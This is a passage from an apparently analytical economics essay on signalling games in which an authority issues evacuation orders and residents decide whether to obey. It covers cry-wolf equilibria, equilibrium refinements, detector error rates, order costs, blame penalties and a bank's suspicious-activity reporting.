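At a precision of 0.8, the threshold of 0.0135% is just above γ_n (0.0125%), so the manuscript's condition holds. But the threshold is far below the prior of 0.05%, and the manuscript's formula for M then gives an issuing rate of about 39, which is impossible for a probability. Algebra shows that the formula gives a value below 1 if and only if k_R is greater than π.

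Changing the detector's precision can't fix the illustration, because neither the prior nor the receiver's threshold depends on precision. Using the 0.1% prior in the manuscript's text would widen the gap. With the other numbers unchanged, the cry-wolf effect occurs at a precision of 0.8 only if leaving costs between $743 and $2,966, a range that includes the running example's $1,000.

The formulas for M and r are correct wherever the cry-wolf equilibrium exists, and so is the paper's account of why it exists. However, the claim that a firm with these costs would see this equilibrium is wrong. Rigos and colleagues call constant orders "quite implausible", since both sides would then prefer the receiver to leave from the start, but constant orders follow from their own figures at two of the three precisions.

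### What it means to obey 23% of the time

Few people decide whether to flee by choosing at random with, say, a 23% chance of leaving. Indifferent players also have no reason to choose the exact probabilities that the equilibrium requires. Both problems disappear if the probabilities represent shares of a population whose members differ slightly.

Suppose the cost of leaving varies evenly across households, from $950 to $1,050. Each household knows its own cost and has a definite best choice, so nobody randomises. When an order carries an avoidable loss of $973, the 23% of households with costs below that leave and the rest stay. The authority must dilute its orders slightly more to bring the avoidable loss down from $1,000 to $973, which raises its issuing rate from 68% to 71%. Nothing else changes.

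The authority's mixing has a similar interpretation. Suppose the cost of an order varies from $19 to $21 a head, depending on police overtime and other things that residents can't see. After a quiet signal, the authority issues an order on the cheaper days and stays silent on the more expensive ones. For it to issue orders after the required 60% of quiet signals, residents would need to comply about 23.6% of the time, instead of 23.3%. The orders look random to residents, although the authority has a reason for each one.

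### Why the receiver gains nothing

In the cry-wolf equilibrium, the receiver is no better off than in a town with no detector and no orders. After an order, staying and leaving cost the receiver the same on average, so the receiver could stay after every order without changing their average cost. A receiver who always stays loses d_R whenever a threat arrives, an average of π·d_R, or $750, per occasion. Someone in a town with no warnings would pay the same amount.

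Over 100,000 occasions, the cost of leaving and the losses it averts both total about $16.0 million. A receiver leaves on 15,959 occasions at $1,000 each, and on 10.7 of those, leaving averts 99% of a $1.5 million loss.

| Average per occasion | No orders | Orders after threat signals only, always obeyed | Cry wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an order | 0% | 20% | 68% |
| Chance that the receiver leaves | 0% | 20% | 16% |
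| Share of threats for which the receiver is away | 0% | 80% | 21% |
| Receiver's cost | $750 | $356 | $750 |
| Authority's cost | $750 | $180 | $620 |

The authority still gains about $130 an occasion, because it bears little of the cost of leaving. Both players would do far better under the middle column, but with these costs they can't reach it unless the authority can bind itself in advance to stay silent after quiet signals. Once a quiet signal has arrived and residents are ready to obey, the authority is $66 better off issuing a warning, even if it promised not to.

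The result holds exactly only for an indifferent receiver. Households in a real city differ, and those with lower costs than the marginal household do gain from diluted warnings. If costs range from $950 to $1,050, the largest gain is under $17 per occasion. If they range from $500 to $3,500, the marginal household has a cost of about $1,200 and the authority issues orders 55% of the time. A household that can leave for $800 then gains about $220 per occasion compared with staying at home. The 77% of households with costs above $1,200 never leave, so they gain nothing from the warning system.

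### The equilibrium in which no order ever comes

The example also has an equilibrium in which the authority never issues an order because receivers would ignore one. Bayes' rule can't exclude this kind of equilibrium. Whether it is plausible depends on what receivers could reasonably believe if the authority did issue an order.

Kreps and Sobel explain that if a definition of equilibrium puts no limits on the response to unexpected messages, a receiver can deter a message by threatening to "blow up the world" if it arrives. Requiring the response to be sensible given some belief removes such threats, but it leaves a milder kind, in which the receiver "threatens with beliefs". Residents make this milder threat when they would attribute any order to a quiet signal.

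Rigos and colleagues use sequential equilibrium, which limits these beliefs by assuming that the authority occasionally makes a mistake. Every order, even a mistaken one, follows either a threat signal or a quiet signal, so the posterior after a surprise order must be between γ_n and γ_t. A receiver who could leave for $150 would want to go even after a quiet signal, when the avoidable loss is $186. That receiver could justify ignoring an order only by believing that orders are a sign of safety, which sequential equilibrium rules out.

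With a leaving cost of $1,000, though, the permitted range includes beliefs that would lead receivers to ignore a surprise order. They will ignore it if they think that no more than 29% of such orders would follow threat signals, which is a plausible belief. Threat signals occur 20% of the time, so if mistakes were equally likely after either signal, 20% of them would follow threat signals, and the order would be no evidence about the threat.

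#### The intuitive criterion

A common next step is to ask which types of sender could gain from sending the surprise message. Kreps and In-Koo Cho codified this test, the intuitive criterion, in 1987, and Kreps's survey with Sobel gives it in two stages. The first is to rule out every type that would do worse by sending the message than in the equilibrium, whatever the receiver's response, provided that response is a best response to some belief. The second is to suppose the receiver believes the message came from one of the remaining types. If one of those types is then sure to gain by sending it, the equilibrium fails.

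For the authority that needs an avoidable loss of $1,120, the test leaves only the selective equilibrium. That authority would lose $934 by issuing an order after a quiet signal, even if everyone obeyed, so the first stage of the test rules out a quiet signal as the source of a surprise order. Receivers therefore infer that the order followed a threat signal, and they leave. The authority then gains $1,846 by issuing the order, so the equilibrium with no orders fails.

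The authority in the running example needs only $120. If everyone obeyed a surprise order, it would gain $2,846 after a threat signal and $66 after a quiet one. Since it could gain after either signal, the first stage rules out neither, receivers may hold any belief about which signal preceded the order, and the equilibrium with no orders passes. Wolitzky explains the criterion as an imaginary speech in which the sender argues that only certain types would have any reason to send this message. Here the authority could make the same speech after either signal.

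Rigos and colleagues apply the intuitive criterion, but their table of surviving equilibria lists only the cry-wolf equilibrium for these conditions. They dismiss the equilibrium with no orders because the authority could "induce different beliefs and be better off". That may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the intuitive criterion.

#### The D1 test

A stricter test, called D1, does. It belongs to a family that began with Banks and Sobel's *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games* (1987), which introduced divine equilibrium to exclude implausible beliefs about unexpected messages. D1 compares how readily each type would send such a message. As Wolitzky states it, the receiver should rule out a type if some other type would strictly gain from the message under every response that makes the first type at least willing to send it.

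In the Evacuation Game, the receivers' response to an order is a compliance rate. After a quiet signal, the authority is willing to issue a surprise order if at least 23.3% of people would obey. After a threat signal, it strictly gains if more than 0.7% would. Any compliance rate that gives the authority an incentive to issue the order after a quiet signal therefore gives it a stronger one after a threat signal, and rates between 0.7% and 23.3% give it an incentive only after a threat signal. Under D1, receivers must attribute a surprise order to a threat signal. They then leave, and the authority gains $2,846 by issuing the order, so the equilibrium with no orders fails D1.

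The argument doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Since γ_t is greater than γ_n, the lowest compliance rate at which an order is worthwhile is always lower after a threat signal. The argument does depend on c being positive. If c were zero, the authority would lose nothing by issuing an order that everyone ignored, whichever signal it had seen. At a compliance rate of zero, it would then be willing to issue the order after a quiet signal but would not be strictly better off issuing it after a threat signal, so D1 would rule out neither signal.

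The cry-wolf equilibrium passes all of these tests automatically. Orders and silence both occur in it, so no message is a surprise and Bayes' rule fixes the receiver's belief after each. The constant-orders equilibrium also passes. Silence would be a surprise there, but under the rules of the game, a receiver who hears nothing has no choice to make.

Divinity, Wolitzky's name for the weaker form of Banks and Sobel's original idea, does not rule out the equilibrium with no orders. It requires only that receivers not lower the relative weight of the more easily tempted type. After a surprise order they may therefore keep their prior belief, and at the prior someone with a leaving cost of $1,000 stays at home. Ruling out this equilibrium requires the full D1 inference, in which receivers put no weight on the quiet signal after such an order.

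#### How far to trust the refinements

Economists disagree about whether real players reason this way. Kreps and Sobel report a common criticism that the intuitive criterion and its relatives treat the equilibrium as a status quo the sender can always fall back on. If the equilibrium is suspect, its payoffs are not a reliable benchmark for judging who would gain by departing from it. Wolitzky adds an objection, which he calls the Stiglitz critique, that if senders can make speeches about how to interpret their messages, the game should include those speeches.

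Cho and Sobel (1990) used a closely related restriction on beliefs and relied on an earlier theorem, which guarantees that some sequential equilibrium satisfies it in ordinary signalling games. A test this strict therefore doesn't rule out every equilibrium.

Wolitzky describes newer research that also supports D1. It models a large population of senders and receivers who learn by playing, so every message gets tried at some point and acquires a meaning from experience. The resulting refinement agrees with D1 when all types of sender have the same preferences over the receiver's actions. This holds for the authority in the example, which wants people to leave once it has issued an order, whichever signal it has seen. The likely sequence is that authorities with threat signals are the most willing to try issuing an order, since they have the most to gain, receivers find those early orders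 worth obeying, and authorities then start to over-issue them.

A small change to the game weakens the case against the equilibrium with no orders. Suppose an order goes out by accident 1% of the time, whatever the detector shows, and the authority never issues one deliberately. Receivers now sometimes hear orders, and by Bayes' rule the probability of a threat after an order equals the prior. They are right to stay at home, and the authority is right not to pay for orders that nobody would obey. D1 does not rule this out, because it restricts only the beliefs that follow an unexpected message, and an order is no longer unexpected.

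To escape that situation, the authority would need to issue deliberate orders after only about 1 in 150 threat signals, in addition to the accidental ones. Orders would then be worth obeying. But the authority would have to bear the burden of the first deliberate orders while everyone still ignored them, and receivers would have to notice that the mix of orders had changed.

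## How signal precision and the cost of an order change the outcome

For a town stuck in the cry-wolf equilibrium, Rigos and colleagues recommend a better detector and call a higher cost of issuing orders "wasteful". In the running example, a large enough improvement in the detector can restore full compliance, but so can a higher order cost, which leaves both sides much better off.

### A better detector

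Suppose leaving still costs the receiver $1,000 and only the precision changes. Below a precision of about 0.574, no order can persuade anyone, so the authority issues none. Between about 0.574 and 0.861, the cry-wolf equilibrium holds. Above 0.861, the authority issues orders only after threat signals, and everyone obeys.

| Precision (τ) | Issuing rate (M) | Quiet signals followed by an order | Compliance rate (r) | Threats for which the receiver is away | Authority's gain | Receiver's gain |
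|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0% | 0% | – | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 0.6 | 49% | 15% | 5% | 3% | $13 | $0 |
| 0.7 | 62% | 46% | 9% | 8% | $39 | $0 |
| 0.8 | 68% | 60% | 23% | 21% | $130 | $0 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 65% | 64% | 61% | $393 | $0 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0% | 100% | 90% | $656 | $568 |

The gains are averages per occasion, compared with a town where no order ever comes.

Up to a precision of 0.861, a better detector leads to more needless orders. A threat signal from a better detector is stronger evidence, so the orders that follow threat signals deserve more belief. The authority can then issue more orders after quiet signals before the receiver's belief falls to the threshold. False alarms occur on about half of all occasions at a precision of 0.6 and on about 70% at 0.85, so a town that judged its detector by the number of false alarms would think the better one was worse.

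Better detection also makes a quiet signal more reassuring. The avoidable loss after a quiet signal falls from $495 at a precision of 0.6 to $131 at 0.85. The authority therefore gains less from a needless order, and compliance rises because more people have to obey before such an order is worth its cost. The orders mean no more than before, since an order leaves the receiver with the same 0.067% belief at every precision in this range.

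At a signal precision of 0.861, the avoidable loss after a quiet signal is $120, which just covers the cost of the evacuation and the order when everybody obeys. Above that precision, an order after a quiet signal isn't worthwhile at any level of compliance, and the issuing rate drops from 71% to 14%.

Receivers gain nothing from better detection until it reaches 0.861. An upgrade from 0.6 to 0.85 multiplies the authority's gain by about thirty but leaves receivers no better off than they would be with no warning system. Once detection crosses 0.861, receivers' gain jumps to about $500 an occasion. The authority's gain climbs steeply near that point but doesn't jump, and is about $623 just below and just above it. An authority that counts only its own benefit therefore has no particular reason to pay for the last small improvement that would help receivers.

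Rigos and colleagues are right that better detection can end the cry-wolf effect, but in this example a partial upgrade leads to more orders without benefiting the people who hear them. An upgrade past 0.861 would work only once residents knew about it, but they would probably soon infer it from the drop in orders, from 68% of occasions to 14% or fewer.

*Competence Implies Credibility* (Moscarini, 2007) found a similar relation for central banks. The bank privately reads the state of the economy and announces its intentions through cheap talk. The more precise its reading, relative to its temptation to stimulate output with surprise inflation, the finer the distinctions it can credibly make. A central bank can therefore add distinctions one at a time as it becomes more competent, while an authority that can only issue an order or stay silent has just one to make, so the receiver's benefit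 comes in a single step.

### Missed threats and false threat signals

A single precision figure assumes that the detector is equally reliable on dangerous and safe occasions. Few detectors are. Let h be the hit rate, the chance of a threat signal when there is a threat, so that the miss rate is 1 − h. Let f be the false-signal rate, the chance of a threat signal when there is none. Bayes' rule in odds then gives:

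odds of a threat after a threat signal = prior odds × h ÷ f

odds of a threat after a quiet signal = prior odds × (1 − h) ÷ (1 − f)

With the example's costs, an order can persuade the receiver only if h ÷ f is above 1.35. Among reasonably good detectors, h varies by a factor of less than two while f can vary a hundredfold, so whether an order can persuade the receiver depends mainly on the false-signal rate, f. The authority stops over-issuing only if (1 − h) ÷ (1 − f) is below 0.16. Among the same detectors, 1 − f stays close to 1 while the miss rate, 1 − h, can vary widely, so whether the authority over-issues depends mainly on the miss rate.

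The detector of precision 0.8 misses 20% of threats and gives false threat signals on 20% of safe occasions. If engineers eliminated every false threat signal but the detector still missed 20% of threats, a threat signal would be proof of danger. The authority would still issue orders on 70% of occasions, almost all of them after quiet signals, and only 41% of people would obey. This is because the missed threats keep the avoidable loss after a quiet signal at $149, and the authority needs only $120 to issue an order.

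If the engineers instead cut the miss rate from 20% to below 13% and leave the false signals alone, the over-issuing stops.

Many detectors have an adjustable trigger, so an operator can reduce misses by accepting more false signals. Suppose a more sensitive setting cuts the miss rate from 20% to 10% but raises the false-signal rate from 20% to 35%. The authority can now trust a quiet signal enough to stay silent after it, even though the detector is wrong far more often overall because safe occasions vastly outnumber dangerous ones. The authority issues orders only after threat signals, everyone obeys, and the receiver gains about $318 an occasion instead of nothing, despite leaving home on 35% of occasions.

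The two error rates can differ widely in forecasters' records. *Emergency Decision Making and Disaster Recovery* (Mahdavian, 2020) reprints the full paper on flood evacuation by Wiens and colleagues, which uses separate rates. For a severe flood, they use a hit rate of 75% and a false-signal rate of 2%, based on an evaluation of Canadian flood warnings. For an extreme flood, where there is less evidence, they assume 60% and 6%.

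In the running example, the severe-flood figures would produce an issuing rate of 68% and a compliance rate of 22%. Those rates are almost exactly the same as with a precision of 0.8, although the false-signal rate is only a tenth as high. With the extreme-flood figures, compliance would be about 9%.

### A flood model in which everyone sees the forecast

The Warning Compliance Model by Wiens and colleagues combines forecast precision, evacuation costs and trust in a single calculation for a town with a coastal zone and an inland zone. A severe flood, expected once in 50 years, reaches only the coast. An extreme flood, expected once in 500 years, covers the whole town. The local government can order a coastal evacuation, a full evacuation or none, but it can't force anyone to go.

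The weather service publishes its forecast, so residents and the government agree about the chance of a flood, but the government knows more about how much damage a flood would do to this particular town. Residents therefore learn something about the damage from an order, whereas in the Evacuation Game they learn about the probability of a threat.

Residents combine the order with their own guess:

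expected impact = trust × order + (1 − trust) × own guess

An order to leave counts as 1 and an all-clear counts as 0. Trust runs from 0 to 1. Someone with a trust of 0.3 and a guess of 0.5 would expect an impact of 0.65 after an order to leave and 0.35 after an all-clear. They multiply that impact by the chance of a flood and the harm it could do, then compare the result with the cost of leaving, allowing for the risk of getting stuck in traffic.

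The gap between 0.65 and 0.35 changes the decision for a range of forecasts that Wiens and colleagues call the zone of compliance. Residents stay if the chance of a flood is below this zone and leave if it is above, whatever the government tells them. More trust widens the zone.

With the paper's calibrated figures and fairly low trust in the government, coastal residents would leave after a severe-flood warning even without an evacuation order. The paper still advises the government to issue an order, because people who trust it might take the lack of an order to mean they are safe.

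Inland residents stay even when warned of an extreme flood. Such floods are so rare that a warning raises the probability of one only to about 0.07%, and residents would need a probability of about 0.11% to leave. A government that counted only deaths and injuries would want them to leave, but they would refuse even if they trusted it completely. Once the government also counts hardship and lost business, it no longer wants them to leave.

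In the Warning Compliance Model, trust is a fixed number. Residents give an order the same weight whether the government issues one a year or one a day, so the government cannot lose credibility by issuing too many. In the Evacuation Game, by contrast, receivers decide how much weight to give an order by considering what the authority stands to gain. The Warning Compliance Model is useful for calculating how much trust a given order would need, but it can't explain why a government has that much trust or how the government might lose it.

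### What receivers can see for themselves

Residents usually have some evidence of their own. Mahdavian and colleagues surveyed people in Catcliffe, an English village that flooded in 2007, and in Passau, a German city that flooded in 2013. Respondents said they first learned of the danger from other people and from watching the water rise, before any siren or loudspeaker.

A receiver with a cue of this kind has to combine it with the order. In odds, the two pieces of evidence multiply:

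odds of a threat = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the order × likelihood ratio of the cue

A likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if there is a threat, divided by the chance of seeing it if there is none. The formula requires the cue and the detector to make their mistakes independently. If the mayor's camera and the resident's nose both react to the same harmless bonfire, multiplying the ratios counts the bonfire twice.

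Suppose the cue is right 70% of the time and the detector's precision is 0.8. An alarming cue has a ratio of 70 ÷ 30, or 2.33, and a reassuring one has a ratio of 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43. With the example's costs, the receiver leaves if the order's ratio times the cue's ratio is more than 1.35.

| | Alarming cue | Reassuring cue |
|---|---|---|
| Orders follow threat signals only (ratio 4) | 9.3, leave | 1.7, leave |
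| Orders come every time (ratio 1) | 2.3, leave | 0.43, stay |

An order from an authority that issues them selectively is strong enough to override a reassuring cue. If the authority issues an order every time, the order has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the receiver's odds unchanged, so the receiver acts on the cue alone.

In this example the authority would issue an order every time, even after a quiet signal, when the avoidable loss is $186. If only people with alarming cues obey, they include 70% of those in danger, which is worth $130 to the authority. They leave on only 30% of safe occasions, so the evacuation costs it an average of $30 instead of $100. After paying $20 for the order, it is $80 better off. If everyone obeys, it is $66 better off. Either way it has no reason to stay silent, so people never learn what the detector shows.

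The cue changes the cry-wolf result because the people who respond to a needless order are now those with some other reason to worry, rather than a random 23%. This selection makes a broad order more attractive to the authority.

Both sides do better than in the cry-wolf equilibrium, the receiver by about $220 per occasion and the authority by about $470. But the receiver's gain comes entirely from the cue, and it is smaller than the $394 that a receiver with no cue would gain from selective orders.

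Allowing people to leave without an order wouldn't necessarily change this. If they took the authority's silence to mean that its signal was quiet, that would outweigh an alarming cue, because the two ratios multiply to only 0.58. They would stay at home, and the authority would still have to issue an order before they would act on what they could see.

### Interventions that reveal weakness

Unlike a mayor who orders an evacuation and wants people to be alarmed, a government defending its currency or facing protests wants them to be calm. But a strong response may suggest that the government is worried, which *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) calls a "signal of fear".

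In Lukyanov's model, a policymaker knows how strong the regime is and can take a costly action, such as raising interest rates or putting more police on the streets, to make attacking it less attractive. Many small players see the intervention, and each also has a noisy private signal of the regime's strength. They then decide whether to attack. The regime falls if the attack is larger than its strength.

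In the equilibrium Lukyanov studies, only regimes of middling strength intervene. The weakest don't, because survival is worth less to them than the intervention costs, and the strongest don't need to. When people see an intervention, they can therefore rule out the weakest regimes, and nobody attacks. When they see none, the regime may be either very strong or very weak, and they have to rely on their private signals.

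There are many such equilibria, with larger or smaller interventions. Lukyanov compares them:

- Regimes that intervene always do worse when the intervention is larger, because they pay more for it.
- If private signals are noisy, somewhat stronger regimes that don't intervene do better, because fewer people attack them.
- If private signals are precise, that benefit disappears, and no regime gains from a larger intervention.

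The phrase "signal of fear" overstates this result. In the equilibrium, nobody attacks after an intervention, so the intervening regimes lose money but not public confidence. Lukyanov argues in the discussion that a forceful intervention by a regime of doubtful strength could invite attacks, and cites research on security measures in authoritarian states, but the formal comparison doesn't include that effect.

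The role of private information is the part that carries over to warnings. People interpret the authority's action or silence according to how much they already know from their own observations, as did the resident who was good at detecting smoke. Lukyanov also points out that a policymaker may be better off not knowing how strong the regime is, since an intervention then reveals nothing. The authority in the Evacuation Game has no such reason to prefer ignorance, because its gain rises with precision throughout the table above.

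### A more expensive order

With precision held at 0.8, the compliance rate in the cry-wolf equilibrium is c, the authority's cost per order, divided by about $86. The $86 is what the authority gains from a needless order that everyone obeys, before subtracting the cost of the order. Doubling the order cost therefore doubles compliance, while the issuing rate stays at 68%. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, the cost of a reassuring message to its sender also determines how the other side responds.

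| Order cost (c) | Issuing rate | Compliance rate | Average spent on orders | Authority's gain | Receiver's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 68% | 6% | $3 | $32 | $0 |
| $20 | 68% | 23% | $14 | $130 | $0 |
| $60 | 68% | 70% | $41 | $390 | $0 |
| $90 | 20% | 100% | $18 | $556 | $394 |
| $1,000 | 20% | 100% | $200 | $374 | $394 |
| $3,000 | 0% | – | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Once an order costs about $86, a needless one is no longer worth issuing, even if everyone obeys. The authority then issues orders selectively, its gain peaks at $557, and the receiver's gain jumps from zero to about $394.

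Rigos and colleagues concede that a higher order cost can end the cry-wolf effect by making orders more credible, but they regard the extra spending as waste, unlike spending on detection. They are right in that the extra $66 per order buys no police, buses or information. But the authority issues orders much less often when each costs $86 instead of $20, so its average spending on them rises only from about $14 to $17 an occasion. For that extra $3, the authority gains $427 and the receiver $394.

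The authority would prefer an order to cost $2,200 rather than $20. At $2,200, it would spend about $440 per occasion on orders, most of it wasted, but people would obey.

Better detection still has the advantage if the detector is cheap. With a precision of 0.9 and an order cost of $20, the authority would get $656 and the receiver $568, more than any order cost can achieve at a precision of 0.8. These figures leave out the price of the detector, which the running example does not give. Higher precision also lowers the order cost needed to end over-issuing, from $218 at a precision of 0.7 to $31 at 0.85, so the two remedies are partial substitutes.

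The money need not be wasted. A national government could charge the mayor a $66 fee for each person ordered to leave, which would change the mayor's incentives in exactly the same way and let the treasury keep the money. The mayor ought to welcome this scheme before any signal arrives. After a quiet signal, no mayor would volunteer for it, partly because ordering a city of 100,000 people to leave would cost $6.6 million.

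If an order cost more than $2,866, the authority would not issue one even after a threat signal. Between $86 and $2,866, it issues orders only after a threat signal, so whoever sets the fee has a wide margin for error. Setting the fee slightly too low would be the worse mistake for residents, who gain nothing at $85.

### Free orders and burned money

Compliance falls towards zero as the cost of an order does. At $1 an order, about 1% of people obey, and at zero nobody does. A free order is cheap talk by an authority that wants people to leave regardless of which signal it has seen, so people can't infer the signal from the order. Likewise, in Farrell and Rabin's example, an employer can't judge a job applicant's ability from what she says, because she wants the demanding job whatever her ability.

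In the Evacuation Game, the cost of an order is fixed. In *Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Austen-Smith and Banks (2000) let the sender choose the cost. They extended Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model so that the sender can publicly destroy any amount of money as well as talk. This creates many new equilibria, including one in which the amount destroyed reveals the sender's information exactly.

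In a standard version of the model, the amount burned is twice the sender's bias multiplied by the value being reported (De Haan, Offerman and Sloof, 2011, *Money talks?*). The mayor who wanted residents to prepare for 0.05 more than a storm's true severity would have to burn 0.1 times the severity to reveal everything. Exaggerating slightly would bring residents closer to what the mayor wants, but the extra burning would cancel the gain.

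If this mayor burned money to communicate exactly, the average loss would be about 0.053 including the bias, of which 0.05 is burned money. With the two free words "mild" and "severe", the average loss would be about 0.026, so the mayor would do better to stay vague. For this reason, De Haan and colleagues expected full revelation to be rare. In their laboratory test, senders relied mostly on free messages and burned money only as the conflict of interest grew.

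In *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Kartik (2005) found an error in Austen-Smith and Banks's main theorem, but proved a modified version from which the fully revealing equilibrium still follows. Kartik also showed that, except in knife-edge cases, the option to burn money doesn't make free words informative where they would otherwise convey nothing, though the burned money itself may be informative.

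The note also settles a conjecture by showing that, as the most the sender can burn shrinks to zero, every equilibrium approaches one that is available with cheap talk alone. Similarly, in the Evacuation Game, compliance falls gradually as the cost of an order shrinks, and reaches zero only when orders are free.

#### If the mayor could spend more

Letting the authority choose how much to spend on an order would undermine the cry-wolf equilibrium. The mayor might, for example, visibly raise the cost of an order from $20 to $87 a head by sending out far more police than the evacuation needs. The mayor would then lose money by issuing the order after a quiet signal, even if everyone obeyed. After a threat signal, the mayor would gain $2,779 if everyone obeyed, compared with $649 from an ordinary order that 23% obey.

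By the intuitive criterion, residents should therefore conclude that an $87 order follows a threat signal, and leave. This gives the mayor a reason to issue one after a threat signal. The cry-wolf equilibrium satisfies the criterion in the original game only because the mayor can't issue a more expensive order there.

A real mayor might not be able to do this. The spending would have to be visible and large, at millions of dollars for a city, and residents would have to know roughly how much a needless evacuation was worth to the mayor.

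*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) considers a defender who burns money to discourage a challenger. In one case, the defender would like to burn a certain sum when it is the high type, which has more at stake, and nothing when it is the low type. If the defender can't commit to this plan in advance, the plan fails, because the low type would gain more from being mistaken for the high type than it would lose by burning the same sum. The authority with a quiet signal is in the same position as long as an order costs less than $86.

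### Penalties for false alarms

When threats are rare, charging the authority only for false alarms has almost the same effect as charging it for every order, though it seems fairer to an authority that is right. In the running example, 499 out of 500 orders are false alarms even if the authority issues them only after threat signals.

Suppose the authority pays its usual $20 for each order and a penalty of $66 if no threat follows. The expected penalty is less than a cent below $66 after a quiet signal and 13 cents below $66 after a threat signal. The authority therefore makes the same choices as it would if each order cost a flat $86, and receivers respond the same way.

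The two charges differ more when threats are common. If the prior were 20% and the precision 0.8, a threat would follow half of the threat signals and about 6% of the quiet signals. A $100 penalty for a false alarm would then cost the authority an average of $94 after a quiet signal and $50 after a threat signal. An order would therefore be a signal in Spence's sense, because it would cost less for a sender whose claim is better founded. A flat charge with the same deterrent effect would cost an honest authority almost twice as much.

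It also matters whether the penalty is for a needless order or for a needless evacuation. The Warning Compliance Model has no flat order cost, but the government counts the business revenue lost when people leave and no flood comes. If people ignore the order, no revenue is lost. This kind of penalty acts like an increase in the authority's evacuation cost, w_A. A penalty of about $66, on top of the existing $20 order cost, would be enough to end over-issuing, the same as before.

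If orders were otherwise free, however, the two penalties would have different effects. A $40 penalty for each needless order would produce a compliance rate of about 47%, because the authority would pay it even when people stayed at home. A $40 penalty for each needless evacuation would produce no compliance, because the authority would still gain $46 whenever someone obeyed a needless order and lose nothing when they didn't, so it would issue orders every time.

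A false alarm can also come from an honest order, since an authority that issues an order after a threat signal has done nothing wrong if no threat follows. De Haan and colleagues found that the best explanation of their laboratory results was a model, also by Kartik, in which senders dislike lying, and dislike it more the further their message is from what they know. The equivalent here would be a penalty, either a fine or a bad conscience, on orders that follow quiet signals. A penalty of a little over $66 would end the over-issuing without making honest orders more expensive. An outsider could impose such a fine only by inspecting the detector's records, whereas anyone can see that a storm failed to arrive.

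## Why penalties for missed threats produce too many warnings

A storm that arrives without an order is at least as visible as one that never comes, and a mayor who stayed silent may lose an election or a lawsuit over it. The game so far leaves this out. Let L be the blame cost, a penalty the authority pays when a threat arrives and it has issued no order. The condition for an order to be worth issuing becomes:

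r[γ_i(1 − p)d_A − w_A] + γ_i·L > c

The compliance rate r multiplies the first term but not the second, so an order protects the authority from blame even if nobody obeys it. In the running example, with a precision of 0.8, a threat follows about one quiet signal in 8,000. A blame cost of $80,000 therefore makes an ignored order worth $10 to the authority, half of what it costs to issue.

In the cry-wolf equilibrium, the authority has to be indifferent about issuing an order after a quiet signal. That fixes the compliance rate:

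r = (c − γ_n·L) ÷ [γ_n(1 − p)d_A − w_A]

| Blame cost (L) | Issuing rate | Compliance rate | Threats for which the receiver is away | Authority's cost per occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 68% | 23% | 21% | $620 |
| $40,000 | 68% | 18% | 16% | $658 |
| $80,000 | 68% | 12% | 11% | $695 |
| $120,000 | 68% | 6% | 5% | $733 |
| $200,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% | $770 |

The receiver's cost is $750 in every row. The issuing rate stays at 68% at first because it depends on the receiver's threshold, which blame doesn't affect. Compliance falls linearly, reaching zero at L = c ÷ γ_n, or about $160,000. Above that figure, the authority always issues an order and nobody leaves.

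### Why the collapse holds

Suppose the blame cost is $200,000. After a quiet signal, staying silent saves the authority $20 but costs it an average of $25 in blame, so it issues the order whatever residents will do. Because the authority always issues the order, residents' avoidable loss stays at $743, so they won't pay $1,000 to leave.

Neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. A mayor who stays silent after a quiet signal loses $5 per resident on average, and a resident who obeys loses $257. Even if all the residents agreed to obey, the mayor wouldn't become more selective, because the mayor's gain from a needless order would rise from $5 to about $91.

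Even without the D1 test, a small blame cost has the benefit of ruling out the silent equilibrium, in which the authority never issues an order. Once L is above about $10,000, the authority issues an order after a threat signal even if it expects residents to ignore it, and residents then have good reason to obey.

In the example, the collapse requires blame to be more than 8,000 times the order cost. That is a high ratio for an order that sends out police and buses, but less so for a text message to every phone, which costs almost nothing. The required ratio falls as threats become more common. With a prior of 20% and the same precision, blame of 17 times the order cost would be enough to make the authority issue an order every time.

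The effect also depends on the penalty being for silence. If the authority instead paid an extra $160,000 whenever a threat harmed someone, whether or not it had issued an order, d_A would increase and compliance would fall only from 23% to 19%. The authority would still need people to obey, because an ignored order would save it nothing.

Blame can lead even an authority that counts all of the receiver's $1,000 as its own cost to warn too often. With L at $200,000, there are two equilibria. If residents trust its orders, the authority stays silent after a quiet signal, because a needless evacuation would cost far more than the $25 of blame. If residents ignore its orders, the authority protects itself by issuing them even after quiet signals, when it hopes nobody will follow them. Residents are right to ignore these orders because the authority issues them whatever the signal.

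A more precise detector gives some protection against the collapse, since fewer threats follow quiet signals. At a precision of 0.9, the selective equilibrium survives until the blame cost reaches about $674,000, though the collapse becomes possible at about $360,000. A higher cost of issuing an order also directly offsets the blame cost.

### A bank that reports to the government

American banks face a penalty of this kind. Since 1996, they have had to file a suspicious activity report on any transaction they suspect is money laundering. They send these reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, which passes them to investigators. A bank that fails to report laundering risks a large fine, such as the $50 million that AmSouth Bank paid in 2004, but there is no penalty for reporting an innocent customer. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying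 Wolf”*, made the first formal analysis of this system and concluded that large enough fines make the reports useless.

The model has one bank, one government and one transaction:

1. Chance settles whether the transaction is laundering. The prior probability is π.
2. The bank decides whether to monitor the transaction, at a cost of m. If it does, it gets a threat signal or a quiet signal with precision τ.
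3. A bank that has monitored can file a report, at a cost of c. A bank that hasn't monitored can't report, because the form asks for details it doesn't have.
4. The government sees whether there is a report, but not the signal. It chooses an investigation effort I, which is the probability that it discovers the truth. This costs it k·I².
5. If the government proves laundering, society recovers part of the harm. The harm is h and the recovered share is ρ. If the bank had not reported the transaction, it also pays a fine, F.

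The bank can't tell the government how suspicious it was. Takáts argues that a short report can't include everything a branch knows about its customer, and that nobody can later reconstruct this knowledge to check whether the bank's judgement was reasonable.

If the government puts the probability of laundering at q, it expects to recover q·I·ρh and to spend k·I². Its best effort is therefore:

I = q·ρh ÷ 2k

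Residents in the Evacuation Game either leave or stay, but the government's response rises smoothly with its belief.

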